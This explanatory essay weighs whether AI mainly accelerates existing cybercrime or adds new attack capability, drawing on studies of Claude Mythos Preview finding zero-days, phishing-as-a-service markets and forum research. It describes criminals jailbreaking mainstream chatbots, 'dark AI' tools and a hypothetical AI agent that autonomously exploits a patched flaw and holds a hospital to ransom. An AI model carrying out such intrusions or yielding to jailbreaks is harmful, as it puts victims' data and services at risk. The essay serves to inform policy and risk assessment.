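# Is AI's cyber risk mainly faster crime or new attack capability?

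## What is the disagreement about AI and cyberattacks?

A cyberattack is an unauthorized attempt to break into, steal from or damage a computer system. In the past few years, attackers have used large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, which can write both prose and program code. Most people who study the subject think this increases the danger, but they disagree about how. The acceleration view is that AI mainly makes existing kinds of attack faster, cheaper and more numerous. The new-capability view is that the risk comes mainly from AI systems that can find software flaws or run attacks beyond the ability of human attackers.

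Official warnings tend to combine both views. In June 2026 the heads of the Five Eyes cyber security agencies (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States) issued a joint statement, *The AI shift in cyber risk*. It warned that AI increases the "speed, scale, and sophistication" of threats, on a timeline of months rather than years. Speed and scale fit the view that AI mainly accelerates existing crime, while sophistication is closer to the view that it creates new attack capability. Combining the two is reasonable in a call to action, but it gives little help to someone deciding which to study.

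### How an intrusion works

An attacker who wants to hold a hospital's records to ransom might start with the web server that patients use to book appointments. The first stage is reconnaissance, which means finding out which software the server runs and who looks after it. The attacker then gains first access, perhaps with a stolen password, a deceptive email (phishing) or a flaw in the server's software. A booking server holds little worth stealing, so the attacker next moves through the network, using passwords and permissions from one machine to get into another, until they reach the patient records. The last stage is theft or damage. In a ransomware attack, the attacker encrypts the records, often after copying them, and demands payment.

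Security professionals divide the same sequence into more stages. In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, a Google DeepMind study, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) use a seven-stage chain devised by the arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin. It adds steps such as preparing the malicious code and keeping a remote connection to the captured machine. They look for bottlenecks, the stages that require the most time, effort or knowledge from an attacker. An attacker who writes perfect phishing emails but cannot get past the first machine has gained little, so help from AI matters most at the stages where attackers used to get stuck.

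Now suppose the hospital's booking software requires a password on its login page, but its programmers forgot to require one on the page that downloads a backup of staff accounts. Anyone who guesses that page's address can fetch the backup. The missing check is a vulnerability, a flaw that someone can use to break the system's security. An exploit is the working code or procedure that uses the flaw, in this case a few lines of script that request the page and pull out the passwords. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* compares an exploit to a crowbar, and notes that a sophisticated exploit can take people days or weeks to build. A flaw in a modern web browser, which has several layers of defence, may need a far more elaborate exploit than the hospital's flaw does.

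While the software's maker does not know about the missing check, the flaw is a zero-day and has no fix. Once the maker has announced it and published an update, it becomes an N-day, which is publicly known but still open on every server whose owner has not installed the update. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, argue that N-days are in some ways more dangerous than zero-days, because the update shows attackers where the flaw was. Until a hospital installs the update, its only protection is the time an attacker needs to turn that update into an exploit.

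### The two views at their strongest

Jiwon Lim argues in *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, a commentary for the Washington-based Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), that AI mainly speeds up existing kinds of attack. The security company CrowdStrike counted 89 per cent more attacks by AI-enabled adversaries in 2025 than in 2024, but most of them relied on methods that predate language models, such as ransomware, deceiving employees and stealing passwords. Operators now need less time to carry out these attacks at scale, which Lim calls "a change in timelines, not in type". Lim thinks moderately skilled attackers gain the most, because they know enough to check what a model produces but previously lacked the resources to work quickly. Novices often miss the mistakes in AI-written code, and the leading states' hackers have so far used AI to refine abilities they already had.

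The risk could still be large even if AI only makes existing kinds of attack faster. A hospital that used to have a week to install an update, and now has a day, can lose its records to an attack that uses no new techniques.

Selena Larson, a threat researcher at the security company Proofpoint, is more sceptical. Coker (2026) reports in *Hackers' Overreliance on AI Can Result in Weaker Cyber-Attacks* that she dismissed the idea that AI automatically makes attackers better at hacking as "marketing nonsense". One fraud group's emails got worse after it started using AI tools, and some contained no message. Larson accepts that AI has added speed and scale. Her evidence is limited, though, because a company that detects attacks will see the clumsy ones most easily.

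Nicholas Carlini and colleagues at Anthropic, which develops Claude, argue that AI brings new attack capability. They published their assessment on 7 April 2026, the day Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it initially shared only with selected companies and open-source developers. When a user directed it to, the model found and exploited zero-days in every major operating system and every major web browser. One, in an operating system known for its security, was 27 years old. Carlini had already used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to find several remotely exploitable flaws in Linux. "I have never found one of these in my life before," he told a conference, according to *Claude Code Found a Linux Vulnerability Hidden for 23 Years*.

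Carlini and colleagues argue that although attackers have refined their techniques over two decades, today's attacks are still "of the same shape as the attacks of 2006". In their view, the security industry has reached a fairly stable balance with attackers, but models that find and exploit flaws in bulk could end it. They expect defenders to come out ahead eventually by using the same models to fix software before it ships, but they worry about the years until then.

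Thomas Ptacek, a veteran vulnerability researcher, gives a reason why the balance might be fragile. In *Vulnerability Research Is Cooked* he argues that both good engineering and a shortage of expert attention have protected computers. The few people who can find serious flaws spend their time on prestigious targets such as browsers, and leave alone the dull equipment in regional banks and hospitals. An AI agent is a model connected to tools that takes many steps towards a goal without a person directing each one, and its owner can aim it at every target, however dull. If Ptacek is right, the imaginary hospital is about to lose that second protection. Some months earlier, Adkins, Evron and Schneier (2025) had gone further in *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity*. They wrote that AI agents sometimes surpass elite human hackers, and that attackers might be approaching a "singularity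 event" in which their abilities outrun everyone's capacity to respond.

The two camps mostly accept each other's facts, but disagree about whether abilities like those of Mythos Preview will reach attackers and, if so, whether they will change what attackers achieve. Lim does not dispute what Mythos Preview did, but sees a wide gap between a laboratory result and what criminals deploy. Carlini and colleagues tested a model against software, with no security team trying to stop it.

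### Four ways an attack can be new

Some of the disagreement is about the word "new". In *The Rhetoric of AI Panic*, Lawson (2026) accuses prominent commentators of conflating different kinds of reports about AI and cyberattacks to raise alarm. It is easy to confuse them even in good faith, because asking whether something is "new" can mean asking at least four different questions.

One disagreement is about whether the technique is new. Carlini and colleagues concede that their model relied on well-understood methods of exploitation, and that only the particular flaws and the ways it chained them together were novel. They add that this is little comfort, since most human experts also reuse known classes of flaw. So a sceptic who says that AI has invented no new kind of attack and an enthusiast who says that it has found thousands of unknown flaws can both be right.

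New attackers can also take up an old technique. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, sorts attackers into states, criminals, terrorists, politically motivated "hacktivists", thrill seekers and insiders, and these groups differ widely in what they can do unaided. The security technologist Bruce Schneier, in *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability* (Schneier on Security, 2026), writes that skill and ability have long been separate. In 1998 seven hackers told the US Senate that they could take down the internet in 30 minutes, and whatever they could really do depended on their own skill, while the "script kiddies" who ran other people's tools needed hardly any. AI widens the gap, and Schneier worries that people who skip the training also skip the professional norms that come with it.

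The evidence on unskilled attackers conflicts. Lim reports that novices often fail because they cannot recognise errors in AI-written code, whereas Carlini and colleagues describe Anthropic engineers with no security training who asked Mythos Preview for an exploit in the evening and had a working one by morning. Differences between the models probably explain much of this conflict, since Lim's examples include a cheap tool sold to criminals. Anthropic's engineers are also not typical novices.

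Rodriguez and colleagues distinguish "capability uplift", which lets more people launch sophisticated attacks, from "throughput uplift", which means more attacks at greater speed. They think the primary danger is a collapse in the cost of stages that used to be expensive. The two views start to overlap here, because a large enough fall in cost is hard to tell apart from a new ability. Finding a zero-day can take an expert months. Carlini's team ran about a thousand searches of the operating system with the 27-year-old flaw for under $20,000 in total, and turned up several dozen other findings. A human expert could in principle have found that flaw at any time since the 1990s, but nobody had reported it.

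The remaining question is whether the attack needed a person. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) separates an "uplift" scenario, in which AI works alongside a human attacker, from an "autonomy" scenario, in which AI is the main operator from reconnaissance to final objective. Actual cases fit these categories less neatly. In a breach of nine Mexican government agencies that CSIS describes, one capable operator directed every stage but used two AI tools to work far faster than would otherwise have been possible. Carlini and colleagues use "fully autonomously" to mean that no human took part after the initial request, but they are describing only finding and exploiting a flaw, which is one part of an intrusion. Csernatoni and Pawlak write in *Autonomous Cyber Operations and Europe’s Governance Gap* that the boundary between assisted and autonomous operations is blurring.

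In the hospital example, the maker of the booking software publishes an update on Monday morning that adds the missing password check. That evening, someone with no training tells an AI agent to find organisations that use the software and get money out of them, then leaves it to work alone. The agent compares the old and new versions to identify the flaw, writes a script to exploit it, and finds 300 servers without the update. At the hospital, it collects staff passwords, reaches the patient records, copies and encrypts them, and leaves a ransom note.

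This attack uses routine techniques (an N-day, stolen passwords and ransomware), and an investigator reading the hospital's logs might find nothing unfamiliar in them. But the attacker could not have done it alone, 300 targets in a night is a lot for one person, and nobody directed the attack after the opening request. An analyst who classifies incidents by method would call it ordinary crime, while one who looks at how much a human did would call it a landmark. Larson's view that defence stays the same whatever the attacker uses also holds up to a point, because the update would have stopped the attack if the hospital had installed it by Monday evening.

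### What each view would have people measure

Governments, AI developers and research funders can put only limited effort into assessing AI risks, and they would direct it differently under each view. Someone who holds the acceleration view would track crime by measuring how many attacks succeed, how much they cost victims, and how quickly attackers exploit a flaw after it is announced. Lim wants funding for faster updates, better checks on who is logging in, and layered defences that contain an intruder. Lim also argues that policymakers should not base policy on speculative worst cases.

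Past losses can even be a reason to give cyber risk a lower priority. In Transformer's 2025 article *AI cyberrisk might be a bit overhyped*, John Halstead of the Centre for the Governance of AI said that NotPetya, potentially the costliest cyberattack in history, did $10 billion of damage, and that very large attacks more often cost hundreds of millions. An assessor who expects AI to double or triple losses of that size might reasonably look at other dangers first.

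That reasoning assumes that future attacks will resemble past ones. People who hold the new-capability view reject that assumption and would rather test frontier models, the most capable ones at any given time, for rare abilities before criminals have them. Carlini and colleagues moved from standard benchmarks to real software partly because Mythos Preview was already scoring close to the maximum on the benchmarks, and partly because a model cannot have memorised a flaw that nobody knew about. A later edition of the risk report, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), tests each danger separately. It measures help to human attackers with "capture the flag" puzzles, in which the solver hunts for a hidden piece of text, and autonomy in 32 more realistic simulated environments. Developers also have to decide which abilities should trigger stronger safeguards, as OpenAI does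 with its High and Critical levels.

Crime figures and capability tests both have limits as evidence. Crime figures arrive after the harm, and they may not show AI's part in it, since a well-written phishing email looks much the same whether a person or an AI wrote it. Tests provide earlier evidence but are hard to interpret. The National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026) found no widely accepted framework for evaluating AI's cyber capabilities, and Rodriguez and colleagues point out that defenders cannot learn what to do differently from a high score on a hacking puzzle.

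Their own proposal borrows from how economists measure inflation. They assemble a "basket" of typical attacks, drawing on more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, and estimate how much a model cuts the cost of each stage. The model they tested in early 2025 solved 11 of 50 challenges, and they concluded that AI at that time mainly added speed and scale. That result is long out of date, but the method would still let both camps argue about the same quantity. It depends on a baseline, meaning what an attacker could achieve without the AI system. That baseline is higher than it may seem, because criminals can already rent tools, stolen access and skilled labour from one another.

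## What could criminals already buy without AI?

In the 1980s and early 1990s, before criminals had a market to buy from, a small number of fairly skilled people built their own tools and broke into company and government networks (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026, *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*). Larger communities formed on the early web, where script kiddies started with tools made by experts and gained skills over time.

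Some of the experts then put their tools up for sale. The tools were hard to use, so a second market developed for help with setting them up and running them. As the tools improved, sellers found it more profitable to keep them and charge customers for access and for the work of running them. The market in which criminals rent or buy tools, access and labour from specialists is called cybercrime-as-a-service. Piracy sometimes gave sellers another reason to make this change. After the source code of the criminal program Zeus leaked, selling copies became unprofitable and "Zeus-as-a-service" appeared instead, according to Collier, Clayton and colleagues in *Cybercrime is (often) boring*.

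Cybercrime looks much like an industry. Lusthaus (2025) describes coders, entrepreneurs, managers, street criminals and their protectors, many of them organised into groups that resemble firms. DarkSide and REvil, which carried out the 2021 ransomware attacks on Colonial Pipeline and the software company Kaseya respectively, were professional organisations of this kind.

### What each service replaces

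Suppose someone with little technical skill wants to rob the hospital from the earlier example. Its staff use multifactor authentication, so a stolen password is not enough to sign in. The thief would also need a second proof of identity, such as a code sent to a phone.

Until March 2026, a criminal could subscribe to Tycoon 2FA, a phishing service that got around sign-in codes. An employee who clicked a link in an email saw what looked like a Microsoft sign-in page. The page passed everything the employee typed, including the code, to the real Microsoft site. Microsoft then issued a session token, a piece of data that keeps a user signed in, and the service saved a copy for its customer. Techzine reported a price of about $120 to $350 a month. Customers did not have to build or maintain the phishing system themselves, as the login company Okta explains in *Tycoon 2FA phishing actors disperse,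 branch into new attacks* (2026). RaccoonO365, a competitor that Microsoft disrupted in September 2025, also supplied the text of the emails and imitation Microsoft pages. Its subscribers could enter up to 9,000 target addresses a day, according to Microsoft.

Microsoft (2026) found that customers of the phishing service Tycoon 2FA typically bought mass emailing, hosting and the distribution of malware (software written to do harm) from other suppliers. One supplier, RedVDS, rented out cheap virtual computers. Criminals could also rent malware without knowing how to program, or rent a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, without hijacking any themselves. Another service, Fox Tempest, signed malware, which means attaching a digital certificate so that it passes for legitimate software.

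Instead of phishing, criminals can buy access to a network from initial access brokers, who break in and sell the entry to others. The Council on Foreign Relations describes experienced hackers breaking in and less experienced criminals carrying out the extortion, which greatly reduces the skill the extortionist needs. Other markets sell stolen logins for individual accounts. After large password leaks, criminals took up "credential stuffing", which means trying the same username and password on many websites. YAM Store, a marketplace that Microsoft moved against in October 2026, sold stolen cloud accounts alongside phishing kits, as Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Microsoft disrupts phishing network behind more than a billion scam messages*.

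Ransomware schemes come closest to supplying a whole crime. The developers provide the malware, a dashboard to track its progress, and storage for the stolen files, which they can publish if the victim refuses to pay. According to Collier and Clayton's *A “sophisticated attack”?* (2022), the buyer has to deliver the malware, set the ransom, then collect and launder it. The Washington Times (2021) reported that in many schemes the buyer is an "affiliate" who splits each payment with the developers. An affiliate who pays out of the proceeds needs less money to start than someone who buys the tools outright.

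Denial-of-service attacks, which flood a website with traffic until it stops working, require the least work from the buyer. The customer pays for a subscription to a "booter" service and enters the target's internet address, and the operator does the rest. Collier and Clayton say that an attack like the one on the UK Labour Party's website before the 2019 election costs a few pounds.

The last service turns the proceeds into money the criminal can spend. Cashing out is a separate trade, which the Council on Foreign Relations calls "decidedly less technical" than writing malware. The internet company Cloudflare reports, for instance, that Tycoon 2FA's customers used "mule" accounts under criminal control to commit payment fraud after successful phishing attacks.

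### Packaging other people's inventions

Very little of what criminals could already buy depended on new discoveries. Collier and Clayton argue that criminals hardly ever create new types of attack. Academics and security professionals find most of them and publish the details, while states find others and keep them secret. This research takes time, expensive tools and supportive colleagues, all of which are scarce in the criminal underground. Most new attacks never come into wide criminal use, because turning a laboratory result into a reliable tool is also hard.

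The criminal underground is good at packaging known attacks. Tool builders work through lists of known vulnerabilities and turn them into programs that other people can run. They copy much of their code from public websites and focus their own ingenuity on marketing and ease of use. Collier and Clayton add that almost everyone involved benefits from making the result sound more advanced than it is. When the British internet provider TalkTalk lost customer data in 2015, it blamed "very smart" criminals whose attacks were becoming more sophisticated. The attackers included teenagers who used SQL injection, a technique older than they were that slips commands to a database through a website. People who report AI-enabled attacks have the same incentives to exaggerate.

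Part of their case is now out of date. They wrote in 2022 that phishing kits had barely changed in 15 years, but Tycoon 2FA, which could bypass multifactor authentication, appeared the following year. A newer service, EvilTokens, used no fake pages. It abused the sign-in procedure for devices such as televisions, in which the user types a short code into a genuine Microsoft page. The victim types in the attacker's code, and Microsoft gives the attacker's device access to the victim's account.

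These changes are real, but they still fit the broader claim. Cloudflare describes Tycoon 2FA as a development of earlier phishing frameworks, and EvilTokens relied on a published sign-in standard. Hughes and colleagues think the underground is inventive in adapting mature technology and devising business models, but has little capacity for original research. Their argument covers the ordinary underground and leaves out state hackers and serious organised crime, so we can infer little from it about the most capable attackers.

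Even if few criminals can invent new attacks, many can use attacks that others invent. When researchers disclosed Heartbleed in 2014 and Log4Shell in 2021, both easily exploited flaws in widely used software, attackers hit large numbers of systems within hours. Koch (2026), in *Agentic AI and the Industrialization of Cyber Offense*, expects that AI, too, will reach many criminals through packaged services rather than by making each of them an expert.

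### Why some criminal technologies grow and others stall

A crime that is easy to package can still fail as a business. In *Silicon den*, Anderson, Clayton and colleagues (2021) treat cybercriminals as entrepreneurs and trace how a new crime starts, spreads and levels off. Hughes and colleagues set out this account in six stages. Phishing against multifactor authentication illustrates each stage.

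1. **Preconditions** make the crime possible. Companies moved their email and documents to cloud accounts, so a single login came to open a great deal.
2. **Barriers to entry** keep most people out. Running a page that relays codes in real time takes skill, until someone rents it out.
3. **Pathways to scale** take the crime beyond its first experiments. Tycoon 2FA sold subscriptions through the messaging service Telegram.
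4. **Bottlenecks** slow the growth. Somebody has to search each captured mailbox for something worth stealing, and then launder the proceeds.
5. **Weak or frustrated defenders** allow the crime to continue. Police may know which websites a service uses but be unable to arrest the people who run it.
6. **Saturation** sets a limit. Rival services compete for the same customers and victims.

Criminal businesses also lack investors, so a gang has to pay for new products out of its profits. In a post on the security blog Light Blue Touchpaper, the researchers compare this to running a technology start-up "with the financial infrastructure of an ice-cream stall". This lack of funding helps to explain why the underground does so little research.

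Bottlenecks in the cybercrime economy show where help from AI would be valuable. Hughes and colleagues argue that coding is a fairly marginal skill in this economy, and that growth depends more on automating the "boring" work of administration, customer management and cashing out. Police, banks and hosting companies try to make that work harder. Collier and colleagues interviewed people who ran booter services and read posts from criminal forums. They found that operators maintained servers and placated customers, much like any system administrator, and that the work was so dull that operators burned out and closed their services. According to Collier and Clayton, few providers could automate even these chores, and those who could had a huge advantage over their rivals.

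If that is right, an AI system that writes malware twice as fast will change little, while one that answers customers, replaces seized servers and moves money could change a lot. But the evidence comes mostly from interviews and forum posts, and it does not measure how much growth each bottleneck prevents. It is also strongest for cheap, high-volume services such as booters, and a ransomware gang with a professional staff may have different problems.

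### Subtracting the market

Because criminals can already buy attack tools and services, the uplift from AI is what an attacker achieves with AI and the market together, minus what the same attacker would have achieved with the market alone. If a novice runs a phishing campaign with an AI system, crediting the whole campaign to AI would overstate its effect, even if the novice could have done nothing without help, because the novice could also have bought a subscription to a phishing service.

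Tycoon 2FA's customers paid roughly $80 to $230 in subscription fees per victim, based on published figures and a price of $120 to $350 a month. Techzine reports that the service sent 30 million emails a month and had an estimated 96,000 victims since 2023. The security company Trend Micro put the number of users at about 2,000, which gives an average of 15,000 emails a month per customer. The service ran for about 31 months, so it averaged roughly 3,100 victims a month, or 1.5 per customer.

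For comparison, the phishing service EvilTokens used AI to write a different message for each target, and its subscriptions cost $600 to $1,500, according to SC Media's *EvilTokens phishing service scales attacks 1,380% with AI integration* (2026). I assume that customers pay monthly, AI doubles the number of victims, and a novice with no help catches nobody.

| Attacker, over one month | Subscription | Victims | Gain over unaided novice | Gain over Tycoon 2FA customer |
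|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided novice | none | 0 | – | – |
| Tycoon 2FA customer | $120–$350 | 1.5 | 1.5 | – |
| Customer of an AI-equipped service | $600–$1,500 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |

The AI-equipped service adds three victims a month to what a novice would manage unaided. If the novice could have rented Tycoon 2FA instead, the service adds only one and a half, because Tycoon 2FA would have produced the rest.

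The comparison looks worse for AI if money is scarcer than time. The price of the cheapest EvilTokens subscription would have bought five months of the cheapest Tycoon 2FA subscription, enough to catch about 7.5 victims. To be better value, the AI-equipped EvilTokens would need to catch four or five times as many people a month as Tycoon 2FA, or catch richer ones. Some customers evidently thought it worth the price, but they were also paying for a different method of attack and for automation of some of the work that follows a break-in. Cisco Talos notes that Microsoft saw "significantly higher success rates" than in earlier attacks of the same type, but gives no figure to replace the assumed doubling.

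The averages are also crude because a few busy customers probably accounted for most of the victims, some of the 2,000 users may have subscribed only briefly, and email filters will have stopped many of the messages. Still, RaccoonO365 let a subscriber enter up to 270,000 addresses in a 30-day month, 18 times what the average Tycoon 2FA customer sent. If the two services had similar capacity, the low volume suggests that few customers were short of emails to send, and that a chatbot that writes more of them would not have helped much.

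Subtracting what criminals could already buy gives a very different result for zero-days. If the underground rarely finds new flaws, an ordinary criminal with access to the market still has few or none, and almost everything an AI system found for that criminal would count as uplift. The existing market therefore weakens claims that AI has transformed phishing, but it does little to address Carlini and colleagues' concern about models that find unknown flaws in bulk.

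### Where the baseline is weak

The calculation assumes that anyone who wants a service can get one. The price of a phishing subscription will deter few people who are serious about fraud, but a beginner must also pay for hosting, mass emailing and laundering before earning anything.

Trust is probably a bigger obstacle than price. Collier and colleagues note that buyers have to find a seller in communities full of scammers, get the product to work, and then cash out without being cheated. A mainstream chatbot is cheap and doesn't carry the risk of losing a deposit to a scammer. For a loner with no criminal contacts, it may therefore be fairer to compare AI's help with what a novice could do unaided than with what they could buy. But this barrier seems to have become lower. RaccoonO365's Telegram group had more than 850 members, and EvilTokens advertised openly on the same platform.

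Police also disrupt these services. On 4 March 2026 Europol announced that authorities from six countries, working with technology companies, had seized 330 domains in an operation against the phishing service Tycoon 2FA. Microsoft (2026) found that the volume of phishing linked to the service in the following quarter was 92 per cent below its earlier average. CrowdStrike nevertheless reported in *Tycoon2FA Phishing-as-a-Service Platform Persists Following Takedown* that the service had survived. Some of its customers left, and Okta found that they were taking up new kinds of attack.

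The fall is therefore good evidence about one supplier but weaker evidence about phishing as a whole. According to Microsoft (2026), Tycoon 2FA had probably gained customers from earlier takedowns of two other services, RaccoonO365 and Caffeine. Mascellino (2026) reports that another phishing kit, Outsider, produced 700 new pages after Google led an operation against it. For a few weeks, a customer whose supplier disappears is closer to a novice working without help, but the market over a full year is a more realistic baseline than its worst month.

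The hardest problem is that the market now includes AI tools. EvilTokens, an AI-boosted phishing tool, operated until September 2026, when police arrested two people and seized dozens of websites. By then it had hit 12,000 accounts, as Fadilpašić (2026) reports in *Microsoft takes down AI-boosted phishing tool that hit 12,000 accounts*. Within weeks, the security company Malwarebytes described another AI-equipped phishing service, BlueKit, in *AI-powered phishkit arms criminals with account-hijacking tools in 10 minutes* (2026).

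AI's contribution to these services is easy to overstate. *EvilTokens and the Rise of AI-Powered Phishing* reports that, in data from the security company Huntress, phishing that uses the device sign-in trick rose by 1,380 per cent between the second half of 2025 and the first four months of 2026. SC Media attributed the whole increase to EvilTokens, and largely to AI, but the figure covers all phishing of this type, and a new trick can spread quickly because it works, whoever or whatever writes the emails. Huntress has more direct evidence of AI's role in a single wave of attacks on 344 organisations, in which no two messages were identical. This shows large-scale personalisation, but not how many recipients would have fallen for a standard message.

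A baseline therefore needs a date. To find out what a model released this month adds, an assessor should compare it with everything criminals can already buy, including services like BlueKit. To find out how AI as a whole has changed cybercrime, the assessor has to imagine the market without those services. Confusing the two questions can make AI seem to have little effect, because each new model adds only a little to a market that earlier models have already improved. OpenAI's safety framework addresses this by setting its baseline at 2021, before the release of ChatGPT. But that baseline also excludes Tycoon 2FA, which did not exist in 2021, and each year it gets harder to say what criminals would be selling without AI.

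## How much has AI changed ordinary cybercrime?

Criminals who buy and sell services online often discuss them on forums that anyone can join. Hughes and colleagues studied these discussions to learn how the underground had used AI. They searched CrimeBB, a Cambridge Cybercrime Centre collection of more than 100 million posts from forums and chat channels, for words such as "GPT", "Claude" and "vibe coding". They found 97,895 threads that began between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and 10 December 2025.

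To get an overview, the researchers used a topic model, which is software that groups texts with similar content. It produced 122 topics, and they picked out 11 about AI. None of the 11 ever drew more than 100 new threads in a month.

They also read 3,203 threads closely. They picked 600 of these at random, half spread across forums and dates and half across the model's topics. An AI model selected the other 2,603 as being about "vibe coding", which means asking a chatbot for a program in ordinary language and paying little attention to the code it returns.

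The threads the AI model chose were long, detailed and full of people programming with chatbots. In the random samples, such people were a small minority. Other uses of AI were far more common, including some that were missing from the AI-chosen threads. Searching specifically for criminals who code with AI can therefore easily lead people to overestimate how typical such criminals are.

### Dark AI, novices and programmers

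"Dark AI" is a nickname for chatbots, such as WormGPT, that sellers advertise as free of safety rules and often as trained on hacking material. Forum members begged for free access, speculated about the future of hacking, and posted chats in which the bot discussed crime in very general terms. Hardly anyone described using these chatbots successfully. In 2024, people who said they had built one much-publicised product wrote that it was only an unrestricted ChatGPT, and that anyone could get the same results with a known trick. Hughes and colleagues also cite earlier work by Lin and colleagues on 212 such services, which ran on eight underlying systems.

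From early 2024, interest moved to "jailbreaking" mainstream chatbots, or getting them to ignore their safety rules. This also became frustrating, because by the end of the year working methods were hard to find and usually lasted a few days or a week. Some users switched to open models on their own computers, where a jailbreak keeps working because nobody updates the model, but these were slower and less capable. The researchers are critical of the AI industry, yet they concluded that its safety rules were making large-scale misuse by beginners harder.

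Beginners gained little from chatbots. To fix a chatbot's faulty code, they had to know roughly how the code should work, and a ready-made script from the forum was usually more reliable. Many had also joined the forum to learn from other people and belong to a group, and they disliked talking to a machine.

Experienced programmers did save time. One spent an hour trying ten scripts to download emails from a server, then ChatGPT wrote one that worked the first time. But most of these accounts were about day jobs and hobbies, and the models helped with generic programming that people used to look up on websites. When one user explained how to use the Chinese model DeepSeek to hide malware from Microsoft's antivirus software, another replied that malware like this would leave security analysts with little to do. The researchers found no credible account of anyone using a model to discover a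 new vulnerability.

### Where AI did catch on

AI caught on most in schemes that already depended on repeating a low-value task many times. In search-engine fraud, people fill websites with cheaply produced text, push them up Google's rankings and collect advertising money. Language models made the text even cheaper to produce. One user described turning raw listings of local doctors into hundreds of pages of sentences, which Google would be less likely to reject as empty.

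AI was also damaging the same business. Users complained that fewer people visited their sites, because Google had begun answering searches with AI summaries and some people had stopped using search engines. They responded by producing even more pages, each of which earned less. Some tried to get chatbots to recommend their brands instead. One claimed to own more than 30 per cent of the sources a chatbot used on a niche subject, but had gained no visitors from it.

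Romance scams showed a similar pattern. One seller of fake sexual content answered messages in a cloned voice and used a fake face on live video calls with the most suspicious customers. Others said that people had become warier or had turned to chatbots for romance instead. Some advised charging more for conversation with a real woman because automated conversation had become so common.

In both trades, AI lowered the cost of making a product whose price was also falling. A count of fake web pages or scam messages would show rapid growth, even though the people producing them complained about their income.

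### Two scenarios for the industry

Hughes and colleagues compare their findings with two imagined futures, an upper and a lower bound. The upper bound is the "Stand-Alone Complex", a name from the Japanese science-fiction series *Ghost in the Shell*. In this future, AI agents do most of the work that criminals now buy from one another, and a single person can run a "crime-gang-in-a-box". The thief who wanted to rob the hospital could use one product to send the phishing emails, search the captured mailboxes and move the money, instead of buying from several suppliers. Some human work would remain, because improvised tools break and police interfere. Gangs would also compete harder for the same hijacked computers and customers.

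The lower bound for AI's effect on ordinary cybercrime is "vibercrime", in which coding assistants make skilled criminals a little more productive and bring in beginners, who sell fragile tools they don't understand. A criminal business might need fewer staff, but it would still make money the same way.

The researchers place the evidence up to the end of 2025 at or below this lower bound. Vibercrime would require AI to lower the barrier to entry, and they found no significant evidence of beginners succeeding with AI where they would otherwise have failed. The Stand-Alone Complex would require agents that run the business, and they found almost no discussion of using agents to set up servers, manage botnets or cash out. They saw "glimmers" of it only among people who had already spent years using large numbers of bots to trick the big platforms.

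Their explanation is that programming was never the main obstacle to cybercrime. They suggest that AI's largest effect on cybercrime may even be indirect, if programmers lose their jobs to AI and some turn to fraud.

These findings count against the view that AI mainly speeds up crime, at least for ordinary crime before 2026, because AI had mainly sped up the least profitable schemes. They are weaker evidence against the view that it mainly adds new attack capability, because ordinary cybercriminals hardly ever found their own vulnerabilities before AI either.

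### What forum posts leave out

Open forums reveal little about organised gangs, invitation-only groups and state hackers. Their members mostly discussed deepfake fraud against companies as something they had read about in the news, and the researchers suspect that more professional criminals carry it out. If so, the study misses one of the more lucrative uses of AI.

Successful criminals may also keep quiet. Hughes and colleagues reply that if AI methods worked well, somebody would have sold tools or guides, as forum members usually do. This is a good argument for crimes that rely on a mass market, but silence can be hard to interpret. Discussion of AI-written articles peaked early and then declined, which the researchers take as a sign of success because people stop swapping tips once a method works. Discussion of dark AI also declined, and they take that as a sign of disappointment. Their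 close reading supports both interpretations, but they could not have distinguished success from disappointment by counting threads alone.

In a test on six boards devoted to AI, the topic model left 43.7 per cent of the threads unsorted, so the monthly counts are too low. The model could also miss a new criminal use altogether, because it needed at least ten similar threads to form a topic.

The data also end four months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. In 2026, security companies described the AI-equipped phishing services EvilTokens and BlueKit. The researchers had treated the absence of such products as evidence. Google's reports of criminals using AI agents are also from 2026.

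*All the Pieces Matter!* (2026), a later survey published in November, still found AI mostly in the preparation of crimes. It divides discussion of fraud on the dark-web forum Dread into six stages. Most of the AI discussion belonged to an early stage called "capability". Posts about AI at that stage attracted no more attention than other posts, which suggests that fraudsters had come to see AI as routine. "Execution" and "extraction", when criminals carry out the fraud and take the money, together had only 8 AI events out of more than 1,000. AI first came up in one of these stages 18 months after ChatGPT's release and in the other after 27 months. This fits the Cambridge finding that AI had helped little with cashing out. But this survey, too, is evidence of what fraudsters discuss, and some of what they do never reaches a forum.

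### What victims told the FBI

Victims' reports cover the professional gangs that forums miss. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) counts complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center, most of them from Americans. The centre received 1,008,597 complaints in 2025, with losses of $20.877 billion. Of these, 22,364 (2.2 per cent) mentioned AI, with losses of about $893 million (4.3 per cent of the total).

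The shares vary a good deal by type of crime:

| Type of crime | Complaints mentioning AI | Share of that crime's complaints | Share of that crime's losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | 4,356 | 6.0% | 7.3% |
| Fake or fraudulent jobs | 691 | 2.8% | 3.5% |
| Romance and similar scams | 626 | 2.7% | 2.0% |
| Business email compromise | 135 | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| Phishing and spoofing | 803 | 0.4% | 4.8% |
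| Ransomware | 16 | 0.4% | 0% |
| All complaints | 22,364 | 2.2% | 4.3% |

The average loss in complaints that mentioned AI was about $40,000, nearly twice the overall average. About two-thirds of the gap is explained by investment fraud, which costs victims far more than most other crimes and accounts for 19 per cent of the complaints that mention AI but only 7 per cent of all complaints. The higher average therefore doesn't mean that AI makes a fraud twice as lucrative.

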